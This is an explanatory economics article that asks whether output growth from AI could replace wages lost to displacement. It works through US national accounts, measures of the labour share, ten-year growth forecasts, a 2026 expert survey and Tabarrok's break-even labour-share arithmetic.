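# Can AI-generated output replace lost wages? GDP growth forecasts compared with national payrolls

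## What GDP counts and what payrolls pay

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Payroll is all the wages and salaries that employers pay in that year, excluding their contributions to pensions, insurance and social security. Households depend heavily on payroll, which made up half of all personal income in the United States in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, January 2026* (2026). If artificial intelligence (AI) takes over much of the work people are now paid to do (displacement), payroll could shrink while GDP keeps growing. Some people hope that the extra output will make up for the lost pay. Whether it can depends on how soon and how fast output grows, what fraction of it still goes to workers (the labour share), and who owns and who taxes the rest.

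It is wrong, or at least badly incomplete, to test whether AI output can replace lost wages by comparing the dollars AI adds to GDP with the dollars it takes out of payroll and calling the difference a shortfall. Following a wage through the national accounts after a firm stops paying it shows why.

### One total, counted twice

Statisticians avoid counting flour twice, once on its own and again in the price of bread, by adding up value added, which is what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses. A bakery that sells $100 of bread and spends $40 on flour and electricity adds $60 to GDP. If $35 of that goes to the staff and $5 to the government in sales and property taxes, the remaining $20 belongs to the owner, whether the owner takes it out or uses it to replace a worn oven. The owner's share is defined as whatever remains, so the incomes must sum to $60. Adding up these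 incomes for every producer in the country gives gross domestic income (GDI), which therefore equals GDP by definition.

The two published totals still differ a little because the agency builds GDP mostly from spending data and GDI from income data, and "different source data yield different results" (St. Louis Fed, *Gross Domestic Income*). For the third quarter of 2025, that series gives GDI of $30.79 trillion, while the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* gives GDP of $31.10 trillion. The gap of about 1 percent, called the statistical discrepancy in the accounts, is measurement error rather than income that anyone received.

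GDI splits into four parts:

GDI = compensation of employees + taxes on production, less subsidies + profits and other surplus + depreciation

Compensation of employees is payroll plus employers' contributions. Taxes on production include sales taxes, property taxes and tariffs, but not income tax, which people and companies pay out of their earnings. "Other surplus" includes interest, rent and the earnings of the self-employed. Depreciation is the value that buildings, machines and software lose over the year through wear and obsolescence.

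Here is a rough split for the third quarter of 2025, at annual rates. (An annual rate is what a quarter's figure would come to if it went on for a full year, and all the quarterly levels below are of this kind.)

| Part of US gross domestic income | Trillions of dollars | Percent of total |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation of employees | 15.84 | 51.4 |
| Income of the self-employed | 2.12 | 6.9 |
| Rental income of persons | 1.11 | 3.6 |
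| Corporate profits, net interest, taxes on production and small items | 6.64 | 21.6 |
| Depreciation | 5.08 | 16.5 |
| Total | 30.79 | 100 |

The first three rows average the monthly figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Depreciation is GDP minus the $26.01 trillion in the St. Louis Fed's *Net national product*. This estimate is approximate because net national product also includes net income from abroad. The $6.64 trillion is the remainder, so it includes any errors in the other rows. Corporate profits were probably a little over half of it. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) puts them at $4.42 trillion a year later, after 23 percent growth, which implies they were about $3.6 trillion.

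Some of this income is never received as cash. Rental income, for instance, includes an estimate of the rent homeowners would pay themselves to live in their own houses.

### Payroll and compensation in dollars

US payroll, measured as wages and salaries, was $12.97 trillion in 2025, and compensation was $15.77 trillion, according to two St. Louis Fed series titled *Gross Domestic Income*. GDP averaged roughly $30.8 trillion over the four quarters, so payroll was about 42 percent of GDP and compensation about 51 percent.

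In January 2026, employers were paying at an annual rate of $1.91 trillion into pension and insurance funds and $0.93 trillion into government social insurance. Together that is $2.8 trillion, or about 21 cents on top of each dollar of wages. A worker who loses a job loses most of this too, including any health insurance that came with the job, so a transfer that replaced only the wage would not cover the full loss.

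Compensation was $16.35 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *National Income* series. For the third quarter, Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* lists GDP of $33.01 trillion, and International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (GDI). If GDI was close to GDP, compensation was about $16.4 trillion and payroll, at the usual 82 percent of compensation, was about $13.5 trillion. Both estimates are probably slightly low, because compensation had been growing by more than $150 billion a quarter, which would have taken it to about $16.5 trillion.

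### Why the labour share is 50, 53 or 60 percent

The 49.6 percent figure is the simplest measure of the labour share, compensation divided by GDI. By this measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of the total. But the measure counts everything self-employed people earn as income from capital, which plainly understates labour's share. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (econjared) raises this problem from its author's experience as a self-employed musician. Part of a musician's fee pays for hours of playing and part is a return on the instruments, but the accounts record both as a single number.

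Counting all of the self-employed income in the table as labour income raises the labour share for the third quarter of 2025 from 51 to 58 percent. The true share lies somewhere in that range, and any specific figure requires an assumption about how much of that income to count as labour income.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes US productivity figures, divides the income of the self-employed between wages and returns on capital. Its *Estimating the U.S. labor share* describes two ways of doing this, both proposed by the economist Irving Kravis. The labour approach gives the self-employed an assumed wage and counts the rest as a return on capital, while the asset approach gives their capital an assumed return and counts the rest as a wage. The BLS uses the labour approach in its quarterly figures, assuming that the self-employed earn the same hourly compensation as employees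 in the same sector. On that basis, its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a labour share of 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

That figure also covers only nonfarm business, which produced about 76 percent of GDP in 2025. The agency leaves out general government, nonprofit institutions, households and farms. Excluding government lowers labor's share because government output consists largely of pay, while excluding owner-occupied housing raises it because that housing generates rent but employs nobody. News reports often overlook this distinction. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), for example, presents the same 52.8 percent as a share of national income.

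The 60 percent comes from models, and partly from history. In a speech that EconoTimes covered, the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said that the share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War, before a decline that began in 2001. Economists who grew up with those numbers built them into a standard formula for output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined. If firms pay for each input according to what its last unit adds to output, workers receive the fraction 1 − α of output, regardless of how much capital there is or how productive it becomes. If α is 0.4, the labour share is always 60 percent. *Getting Income Shares Right*, a paper on measuring these shares across countries, notes that many widely used models assume constant shares in this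 way. Crude calculations put the labour share anywhere from about 5 to about 80 percent of national income, depending on the country. The paper gives the assumption some support by attributing much of that spread to undercounting what the self-employed earn from their work.

However, this assumption can seriously mislead an analysis of AI and wages if nobody notices it. When a modeller represents AI as a rise in A, the formula forces wages to grow at exactly the same rate as output.

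A fourth measure gives labour a higher share than the other three. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank on tax policy, objects to dividing by gross income because it includes depreciation, which is not income that anyone can enjoy. Its paper *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* divides net income instead, and finds that capital gets 31.7 percent even if it is assigned everything the self-employed earn. That leaves labour with at least 68.3 percent. The objection is fair as to the level of labour's share, since "less than half of income goes to workers" is true only of gross income when self-employed earnings are not counted as labour's. But a fall in the gross share still matters. If more output has to go on replacing equipment, workers' share of gross output falls even when their share of net income does not, and measuring by net income does not make them better off.

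### Labour income = GDP × labour share

Whichever measure one picks, total labour income equals output multiplied by the labour share:

labour income = GDP × labour share

This is an identity that follows from the definition of a share, and it does not explain causes. It does show that labour income can rise while the labour share falls, if output grows enough. In the US accounts, for example, GDP rose by 4.4 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, from $31.18 trillion to $32.56 trillion, while compensation fell from 50.6 to 50.2 percent of GDP. Total employee compensation still rose by $574 billion, or 3.6 percent, from $15.78 trillion to $16.35 trillion.

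The identity gives the wrong answer when someone takes the share from one measure and the output from another. Sixty percent of $33 trillion is $19.8 trillion, which is $3.4 trillion more than US employees received in the third quarter of 2026 on the estimate above. Similarly, the 52.8 percent applies to the output of nonfarm business, about $25 trillion, not to GDP. An error of $3.4 trillion is over a tenth of GDP, so anyone making calculations about AI and wages needs to state which measure they use.

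### Real and nominal growth

Every dollar figure so far is nominal, meaning it is measured in the prices of its own period. Real growth removes price changes to estimate the change in quantities. Nominal and real growth are usually similar, but they differed sharply in the second quarter of 2026. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 8.0 percent and real GDP at 1.5 percent, so most of the nominal growth was inflation.

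Wages also need to be adjusted for inflation. Total compensation rose by $186 billion from the first quarter to the second, an annual rate of about 4.7 percent. Consumer prices rose at a rate of 5.3 percent on the index that the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses, so employees as a group received more dollars but could buy slightly less with them. Purchasing power fell more per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly compensation in nonfarm business rose at a rate of 2.6 percent before inflation but fell at a rate of 3.3 percent after it.

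Forecasts of growth from AI are nearly always in real terms, while payroll statistics are nearly always nominal, so both must be converted to the prices of the same period before they can be compared. In third-quarter 2026 prices, one percent of GDP is $330 billion.

The growth rates themselves also call for caution because the Bureau of Economic Analysis revises them. The agency later raised its estimate of real second-quarter growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, according to the list of releases in its *GDP Price Index*. It first put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, and *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised that to 4.3 percent less than a month later. AI's contribution to a single quarter's growth may well be smaller than these revisions.

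### Depreciation, and why chips differ from buildings

The "gross" in gross domestic product means before depreciation. By the subtraction above, the United States used up about $5.1 trillion of its capital in a year, roughly a sixth of GDP. Firms earn this money from their customers, so it counts in GDP, but they have to spend it on replacements to keep the capacity they had. A government or an owner can give the money to households instead, but the equipment will then run down.

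How much this matters depends on how long the equipment lasts, and AI chips have short lives compared with most capital. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that last five years and bring in $30 billion a year after electricity and staff costs. All $30 billion counts towards GDP, but $20 billion of it offsets the chips' loss of value each year, which leaves $10 billion in income for shareholders, lenders and the tax authorities. A $100 billion building that lasted forty years and earned the same $30 billion would add as much to GDP, but it would lose only $2.5 billion in value a year and leave $27.5 billion in income, almost three times as much.

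This is a reason to discount GDP forecasts when estimating household income. If AI shifts the economy towards capital that wears out quickly, GDP will overstate the rise in what people can consume. The size of the overstatement is hard to estimate because it depends on the useful life of chips, which can become obsolete well before they break.

### One firm and 100 workers

Suppose a firm sells $20 million of services a year and buys $5 million of supplies, adding $15 million to GDP. It pays 100 workers $80,000 each, or $8 million in total, and the other $7 million is mostly profit. (For simplicity, this leaves out employer contributions, which would add about $1.7 million at the national average.) The firm then replaces all 100 workers with an AI service that costs $1.6 million a year. Its output and prices stay the same.

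The firm's purchases rise to $6.6 million, so its value added falls to $13.4 million. The AI vendor's value added rises by $1.6 million, assuming that the vendor and its suppliers are in the same country and hire nobody new. The two amounts still add up to $15 million, so GDP is unchanged. Payroll falls by $8 million, the firm's profit rises by $6.4 million and the vendor's income rises by $1.6 million.

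If the 100 workers then find other jobs at $60,000 each, their new employers pay them $6 million and, if they just break even on the hires, sell $6 million of extra output. GDP is now $6 million higher than at the start, and payroll is $2 million lower. In the usual account of technical progress, output rises in this way, because the workers replaced by a machine go on to produce something else. This assumes that there is demand for what they now make and that they do not displace other workers.

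Finally, if competition forces the firm to cut its prices so that customers pay $5 million less for the same services, the firm's extra profit shrinks from $6.4 million to $1.4 million. Nominal GDP also falls by $5 million, to $1 million above its starting level. Real GDP stays $6 million above its starting level because the quantities have not changed.

| Change from the start, in millions of dollars | AI replaces the workers | Workers take jobs at $60,000 | Firm also cuts prices |
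|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | −8.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Firm's profit | +6.4 | +6.4 | +1.4 |
| Vendor's income | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Nominal GDP | 0 | +6.0 | +1.0 |
| Customers' saving from lower prices | 0 | 0 | +5.0 |
| Real GDP, at the original prices | 0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |

In the last column, most of the gain has gone to customers and isn't recorded as anyone's income. The displaced workers benefit only to the extent that they buy what the firm sells. If the firm sells legal services to companies, the workers may benefit very little, at least until those companies cut their own prices.

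In the first column, workers lose $8 million in wages while GDP stays the same. That money becomes $6.4 million of profit and $1.6 million of income for the vendor, so it is still available to replace the lost wages, but comparing only added output with lost wages would miss it. On a national scale, if the labour share fell by one percentage point while GDP stayed at $33 trillion, employees would lose $330 billion a year and the recipients of other incomes would gain the same amount. The money available to replace lost wages therefore includes income shifted away from workers as well as any rise in GDP.

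Two things can reduce the amount available to replace the lost pay. First, if $1 million of the vendor's $1.6 million covers the wear on its chips, only $7 million of the $8 million is income that someone could give up without running down the equipment. Fully restoring the workers' income would then leave someone else worse off than before. Second, if the vendor is abroad, the $1.6 million is an import, so GDP falls by that amount and most domestic taxes cannot reach the money. Even so, the firm's extra profit of $6.4 million would cover four-fifths of the lost pay, even though GDP had not grown that year.

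## Ten-year growth forecasts set against the US payroll

People who expect AI output to make up for lost wages usually have a growth forecast in mind. Since 2023, banks, academics and budget analysts have estimated that AI will add anywhere from under 1 percent to around 16 percent to US output over about a decade. They disagree about how much work AI can do and how soon firms will adopt it. The best-known forecasts all assume that most people who lose work to AI find other work, so they are a bad guide to what would happen if those people did not.

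### What the forecasts come to in dollars

In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could eventually raise world GDP by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion a year. They also estimated that it could raise the growth of US labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. Those ten years would begin once about half of businesses had adopted the technology, rather than in 2023. The electric motor and the personal computer reached that level of adoption about twenty years after the initial breakthrough.

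The two figures are hard to reconcile. If people work the same hours, productivity growth that is 1.5 percentage points faster for ten years leaves output about 16 percent higher than it would otherwise be. The forecast for the world as a whole uses 1.4 points, which compounds to about 15 percent, roughly twice the announced 7 percent. Slower adoption in poorer countries may account for part of the gap, but Hatzius and colleagues do not show how they derived one number from the other, so the table below includes both.

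Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, forecast much less growth. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that over ten years AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent and GDP by between 0.93 and 1.56 percent, depending on how much firms invest.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that estimates the economic effects of public policy, used Acemoglu's method with larger inputs. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimated that AI would raise US GDP 1.5 percent above its no-AI path by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. In this forecast, AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then shrinks each year as firms run out of tasks worth handing over to AI.

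The forecasts by Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu are out of date because they rest on what models could do in 2022 and 2023. In Goldman's central case, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, such as working out the interest cost of financing a building. They included level 6 tasks, such as analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital, only in a scenario of "much more powerful" AI that added 2.9 points a year. Models can now handle tasks well above level 4.

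Estimates have not consistently risen as AI models have improved. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, undated but apparently from late 2023, had already cut the bank's estimate of the boost to US growth to 0.4 points by 2034. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes the official projections for the US Congress, expected in February 2026 that investment in AI and its use would raise total factor productivity growth by 0.1 points a year over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. A Yale scenario described in Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) has productivity growing by 2.5 percent a year for five years, against 1.8 percent over the past decade. Fruits and Stout's review *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) cites the most optimistic of the newer figures, from a 2025 model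 by Erkan Erdem and Dileep Birur in which rapid adoption adds $2.48 trillion to US GDP by 2030.

| Forecast | Gain in US output, percent | Trillions of dollars a year | Percent of US compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues, 1.5 points a year for ten years | 16 | 5.3 | 32 |
| Hatzius and colleagues, 7 percent of GDP | 7 | 2.3 | 14 |
| Acemoglu, TFP only, ten years | 0.66 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
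| Acemoglu, GDP, ten years | 0.93–1.56 | 0.31–0.51 | 1.9–3.1 |
| Goldman Sachs, 0.4 points a year by 2034 | 1.8 | 0.59 | 3.6 |
| Arnon, by 2035 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Arnon, by 2055 | 3 | 0.99 | 6.0 |
| Arnon, by 2075 | 3.7 | 1.22 | 7.4 |
| Erdem and Birur, by 2030 | 7.5 | 2.48 | 15 |
| Congressional Budget Office, TFP only, ten years | 1.0 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| Yale scenario, five years | 3.5 | 1.2 | 7.0 |

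The dollar figures come from applying each percentage to the US economy of the third quarter of 2026, except Erdem and Birur's, which was already in dollars. GDP that quarter was $33.0 trillion and compensation was about $16.4 trillion. The 1.8 percent figure assumes that the boost builds evenly from 2027 to 2034, and the Yale row is the difference between 2.5 and 1.8 percent growth. The last column would be about a fifth higher if measured against payroll alone, without employer contributions.

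If AI cut total compensation by a tenth, employees would lose $1.6 trillion a year. The only forecasts of added output that exceed this loss are the 2023 Goldman Sachs figures and Erdem and Birur's estimate. The comparison leaves out the income that moves from workers to owners, and it has a worse fault related to where the added output comes from.

### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu's and Arnon's figures both rely on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Economists can use it to calculate the whole economy's gain from savings on particular tasks.

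Suppose translation makes up 2 percent of GDP, and a new tool cuts the cost of translating by 10 percent. The economy can then produce everything it produced before with 0.2 percent fewer resources, because 10 percent of 2 percent is 0.2 percent. If the translators and equipment that are no longer needed go to work elsewhere, and are worth about as much there, total output rises by 0.2 percent. Doing the same for every task that AI affects, and adding up the results, gives:

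gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

This leaves out the adjustments firms would make if translation became cheaper, such as buying more of it, changing their prices and moving staff around. Hulten showed that, for a small improvement in a competitive economy, these adjustments add almost nothing to the total. Before the improvement, firms had already placed workers where they earned the most, so the last worker in one job was worth about as much as the last worker in another, and moving a few of them changes output very little.

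A modest saving on a large task can therefore affect GDP far more than excellent performance on a small one. The theorem holds only if markets are competitive and the change is small. The second condition is reasonable for the AI of 2023 but hard to defend if AI takes over a large part of all work.

### Acemoglu's numbers

To estimate the share of GDP that AI affects, Acemoglu started with a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate how much of each of 19,265 work tasks AI could do. Weighted by wages, 20 percent of US work counted as exposed, meaning that AI could do most of the task, though it might cost more than a person. To account for cost, Acemoglu used a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who found that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of exposed tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.6 percent of GDP.

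Acemoglu estimated the cost saving from two experiments. In one, office workers with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster. In the other, customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved problems 14 percent faster. He took the average, 27 percent, as the saving in labour costs. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of costs in the industries concerned, so the saving in total costs is 14.4 percent.

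0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

Acemoglu thought even this estimate was too high, because the experiments tested tasks with a clear measure of success. Diagnosing a persistent cough has no such measure, and an AI system that learns from what doctors usually do will probably do no better than a typical doctor. If about a quarter of the exposed tasks are of this harder kind, and AI saves only 7 percent of labour costs on them, the gain falls to 0.53 percent.

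GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. If capital grows in proportion to output, the gain in GDP is the gain in TFP divided by labour's share, which Acemoglu took as 0.57. A TFP gain of 0.66 percent then raises GDP by 1.16 percent, and a gain of 0.53 percent raises it by 0.93 percent. A larger investment boom would raise GDP by between 1.4 and 1.56 percent, but people would have to consume less to pay for the extra investment.

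Two of these inputs are weak. Arnon objects to the exposed share of 20 percent. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five classes and gave the middle class a score of 0.5, meaning that AI could do between 50 and 90 percent of each task in it. Acemoglu read the score as "50 percent" and left the class out. Including it and giving more weight to the class above it raises the exposed share to 40 percent.

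The 23 percent seems the less reliable of the two figures, and Arnon kept it for the start of the forecast period. It describes the economics of image recognition, which may have little to do with whether a firm should use AI to write contracts or code. Combined with Arnon's 40 percent exposure, a 25 percent saving in labour costs and Acemoglu's labour share, it gives an immediate gain of 1.2 percent. The gain would be 5.4 percent if every exposed task were worth handing to AI. Acemoglu agrees that only a larger share of affected tasks would change the result much.

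### Why the gain is smaller than the wages at stake

If the affected tasks make up 4.6 percent of GDP and labour accounts for 53.5 percent of their cost, wages for those tasks equal about 2.5 percent of GDP. In today's economy that is roughly $810 billion a year, including estimated wages for the self-employed. The gain in total factor productivity is 27 percent of that amount, or about $220 billion.

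So for every dollar of wages firms pay for these tasks, the economy gains 27 cents. The other 73 cents pays for the work itself. In the experiments it went mostly to people, who still wrote and answered customers, but faster. If AI took over the tasks completely at the same saving, the 73 cents would go to AI companies and their suppliers, and the workers would lose the whole dollar.

This is true for any set of tasks, since

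cost saving = wages no longer paid − cost of the AI

and AI always costs something. Giving AI twice as many tasks doubles the gain, but it also doubles the wages at stake, so the gain per dollar of lost wages stays the same. Only cheaper AI improves the ratio. If AI did the work for a tenth of the wage, the gain would be 90 cents on the dollar. Extra investment can push the gain in GDP above the gain in TFP, but even Acemoglu's highest figure for GDP, about $515 billion, is well short of $810 billion.

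The limit no longer holds for very large changes. Suppose an economy runs on labour alone, and AI halves the labour needed for every task at almost no cost. If everyone whose time is freed goes back to the same kinds of work with the same AI, output doubles, and the gain is twice the wages that firms first saved. This is the best case for the view that AI could pay for everything, but it depends entirely on those people going back to work.

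### What the forecasts assume about displaced workers

Even for small changes, the gain in Hulten's formula depends on displaced workers finding other work, as it did in the one-firm example.

Nobody can be unemployed in Acemoglu's model, because people offer the same amount of labour whatever the wage, and the wage adjusts until firms hire all of it. AI can still hurt workers by lowering their pay, and Acemoglu expects real pay to fall slightly for women with little education. In the version where GDP rises by 1.56 percent, average wages rise by 1.01 percent and capital's share of income rises by 0.31 percentage points. The wage rise would give today's employees about $165 billion of the $515 billion gain in GDP.

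Arnon does not forecast employment, and the assumption comes from the formula. The brief does report, as an early warning sign, that employment in jobs AI could do entirely, about 1 percent of the total, fell sharply in 2024 and ended 0.75 percent below its 2021 level. Arnon also leaves out new kinds of work that AI might create, which could make the forecast too low for both output and wages.

Hatzius and colleagues explicitly assumed that AI would fully displace about 7 percent of workers and that most of them would find jobs that were only slightly less productive. In support, they cited research showing that 60 percent of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But they also cited evidence that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles for them.

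Most of their 1.5-point boost came from people who keep their jobs and get more done, and with no displacement the boost was still 1.2 points. But labour productivity is an average over people who are working, so it can rise even if displaced workers never work again, whereas GDP also depends on how many people work. If the displaced 7 percent stayed out of work for good, a 16 percent rise in output per worker would raise GDP by only about 8 percent, which would reduce the $5.3 trillion in the table to about $2.6 trillion.

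Axios reports that the benign case in the Yale scenario also has faster productivity growth "amid continued full employment", with workers moving gradually into new jobs.

The GDP gain in a forecast of this kind cannot replace the wages of people who stay unemployed, because it assumes those same people find new jobs. Suppose AI takes over all of Acemoglu's affected tasks. If the workers find other jobs at their old pay, they have no lost wages to replace, and the country is $220 billion a year better off. If none of them find work, they lose $810 billion, and the $220 billion gain does not appear either, because it was the value of what they would have produced in new jobs, less the cost of the AI. GDP then stays where it was at best.

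If none of the displaced workers find work, the fund would have to come from their former wages, of which employers keep $220 billion and AI suppliers receive $590 billion. The amount a government could collect from that money depends on profits and taxes, which the growth forecasts barely cover.

### The 2026 survey of economists and AI experts

Comparing lost work with added output requires a forecast of both. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) comes closest. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and participants spent an average of eight hours on it.

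The sample of experts is small and partly self-selected. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this.

Participants first gave the forecast they actually believed. They then answered again for three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030:

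- With slow progress, AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how widely firms use it. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. They made these estimates before later advances in 2026.

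The economists expected the economy to follow much the same path as in the recent past. Their median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5 percent in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, slightly above the 1.9 to 2.1 percent in most official and private forecasts for the late 2020s. They expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6 percent in January 2025 to 58.3 percent in 2050, partly because the population is ageing. They expected so little from such capable AI mainly because firms take decades to absorb a new technology, as they did with electricity.

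| Economists' median forecasts for 2050 | Expected path | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, percent | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Labour force participation, percent of adults | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| Unemployment, percent of the labour force | 5 | 6 |
| Labour share, percent | 50 | 45 |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households, percent | 75 | 80 |
| Median household income, dollars after inflation | 93,175 | 100,000 |

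The growth rates are averages for 2045 to 2049. The rapid case would be a large change, but it has precedents. The richest tenth, who held 71 percent of wealth in 2023, last held 80 percent in the late 1930s. Participation was last that low before women entered the workforce in large numbers. Comparing the rapid case with the slow one, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

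Karger and colleagues calculate that real GDP in 2050 would be $43.7 trillion on the expected path and $54.7 trillion with rapid progress. Multiplying these figures by the forecast labour share in each case gives labour income of roughly $21.9 trillion and $24.6 trillion respectively. Workers as a group would therefore earn about 13 percent more with rapid progress, even though their share of output would be smaller. Of the extra $11 trillion of output, about $2.8 trillion would go to labour and $8.2 trillion to everyone else, mainly the owners of capital.

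The people who leave work would not receive any of that $2.8 trillion. Participation is 3.3 points lower in the rapid case, which removes about one in eighteen of the people who would otherwise be in the labour force. If they would have earned average pay, they would lose $1.2 trillion a year, and replacing it would require a transfer of about 2.3 percent of GDP. The extra income going to owners would be more than six times that amount before taxes and depreciation. But a tenth of households hold four-fifths of wealth, so little of that income would reach the people who had lost their jobs unless a government redistributed it.

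These estimates combine medians from separate questions, so they may not match any single economist's forecast. The survey's labour share starts at 55.5 percent in 2025, several points above compensation as a share of GDP, so the dollar amounts for labour are probably about a tenth too high. The economists' expected path already allows for some effect of AI, so it does not show what would happen without AI.

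Median household income is only 7 percent higher in the rapid case, while GDP is 25 percent higher. The AI experts were more pessimistic than the economists about how the gains would be shared. In the rapid case they expected faster growth, at 5.3 percent a year, but a labour share of 40 percent and a lower median household income of $95,000.

Forecasters within each group also differed widely. Only 5.2 percent of the variance in the forecasts came from disagreement about how capable AI would become, and the rest came from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' ranges for the rapid case, they found about a 14 percent chance that labor force participation would be below 45 percent in 2050. If participation fell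 to 45 percent, replacing the lost pay would take about $5 trillion a year, or 9 percent of GDP, even if GDP still reached $54.7 trillion with fewer workers.

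## Tabarrok's calculation of how far the labour share can fall

In the survey's rapid scenario, workers receive a smaller share of output than on the expected path but earn more in total, because the economy is much larger. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, calculates in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) that with fast enough growth, labour's share could fall by more than half without reducing total labour income. The arithmetic is sound, but it describes the economy ten years from now, and pay could fall much sooner.

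### The break-even labour share

Let G be GDP with AI divided by GDP on the no-AI path. If AI makes the economy a third larger, G is 1.33. Labour income is GDP multiplied by the labour share, so workers as a group earn the same on both paths when

new labour share × G = old labour share

Dividing both sides by G gives the lowest share at which they lose nothing:

break-even labour share = old labour share ÷ G

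If the actual share is lower than this, the gap between the two is what workers are missing, as a fraction of the new GDP:

required transfer = (old labour share ÷ G) − new labour share

When the result is negative, workers are ahead and need no transfer.

Tabarrok assumes that without AI, real GDP per person would grow by 2 percent a year and labour would keep receiving 60 percent of it. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, GDP per person after ten years would be (1.05 ÷ 1.02)^10, or 1.34, times what it would have been without AI. Labour would then earn the same as without AI if its share fell to about 45 percent. With 10 percent growth, GDP per person would be 2.13 times as high as without AI, and the break-even share would be 28 percent.

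According to Tabarrok, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic mention figures like ten percent. That is nearly twice what the AI experts in the survey expected even with rapid progress.

### Three views of the next ten years

Tabarrok applies the formula to three simplified views. The first five rows below come from the published figures and the formula, and the last two are calculated from them to show the implications for workers and owners.

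| After ten years | Pessimist | Optimist | Techno-optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, percent | 2.1 | 4.1 | 10 |
| GDP relative to the no-AI path (G) | 1.01 | 1.23 | 2.13 |
| Break-even labour share, percent | 59.4 | 48.9 | 28.2 |
| Labour share, percent | 56.6 | 51.4 | 22.9 |
| Required transfer, percent of GDP | 2.7 | none | 5.3 |
| Total labour income against the no-AI path, percent | −5 | +5 | −19 |
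| Part of capital's gain that the transfer would take, percent | 74 | none | 9 |

(The rounded inputs give the pessimist a transfer of 2.8 percent. Tabarrok's 2.7 presumably comes from unrounded ones.)

The pessimist thinks AI is too unproductive to replace much labour profitably. Tabarrok attributes this view to Acemoglu, but Acemoglu's own forecast is more optimistic about pay, with average wages rising. In the pessimist's case, labour's share falls by 3.4 percentage points, and the extra growth offsets only about 0.6 of them.

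The optimist, whose view Tabarrok shares, expects automation to create new tasks for people and make some of their existing work more valuable. In this scenario, labour income ends up 5 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and capital income 49 percent higher.

In the techno-optimist's future, which Tabarrok bases on Amodei's statements, AI displaces three-quarters of labour income. That alone would cut labour's share of output from 60 to 15 percent, so Tabarrok's figure of 22.9 percent presumably allows for some new work. He finds this result the most surprising of the three because the transfer is only 5.3 percent of GDP, even though labour receives less than a quarter of output.

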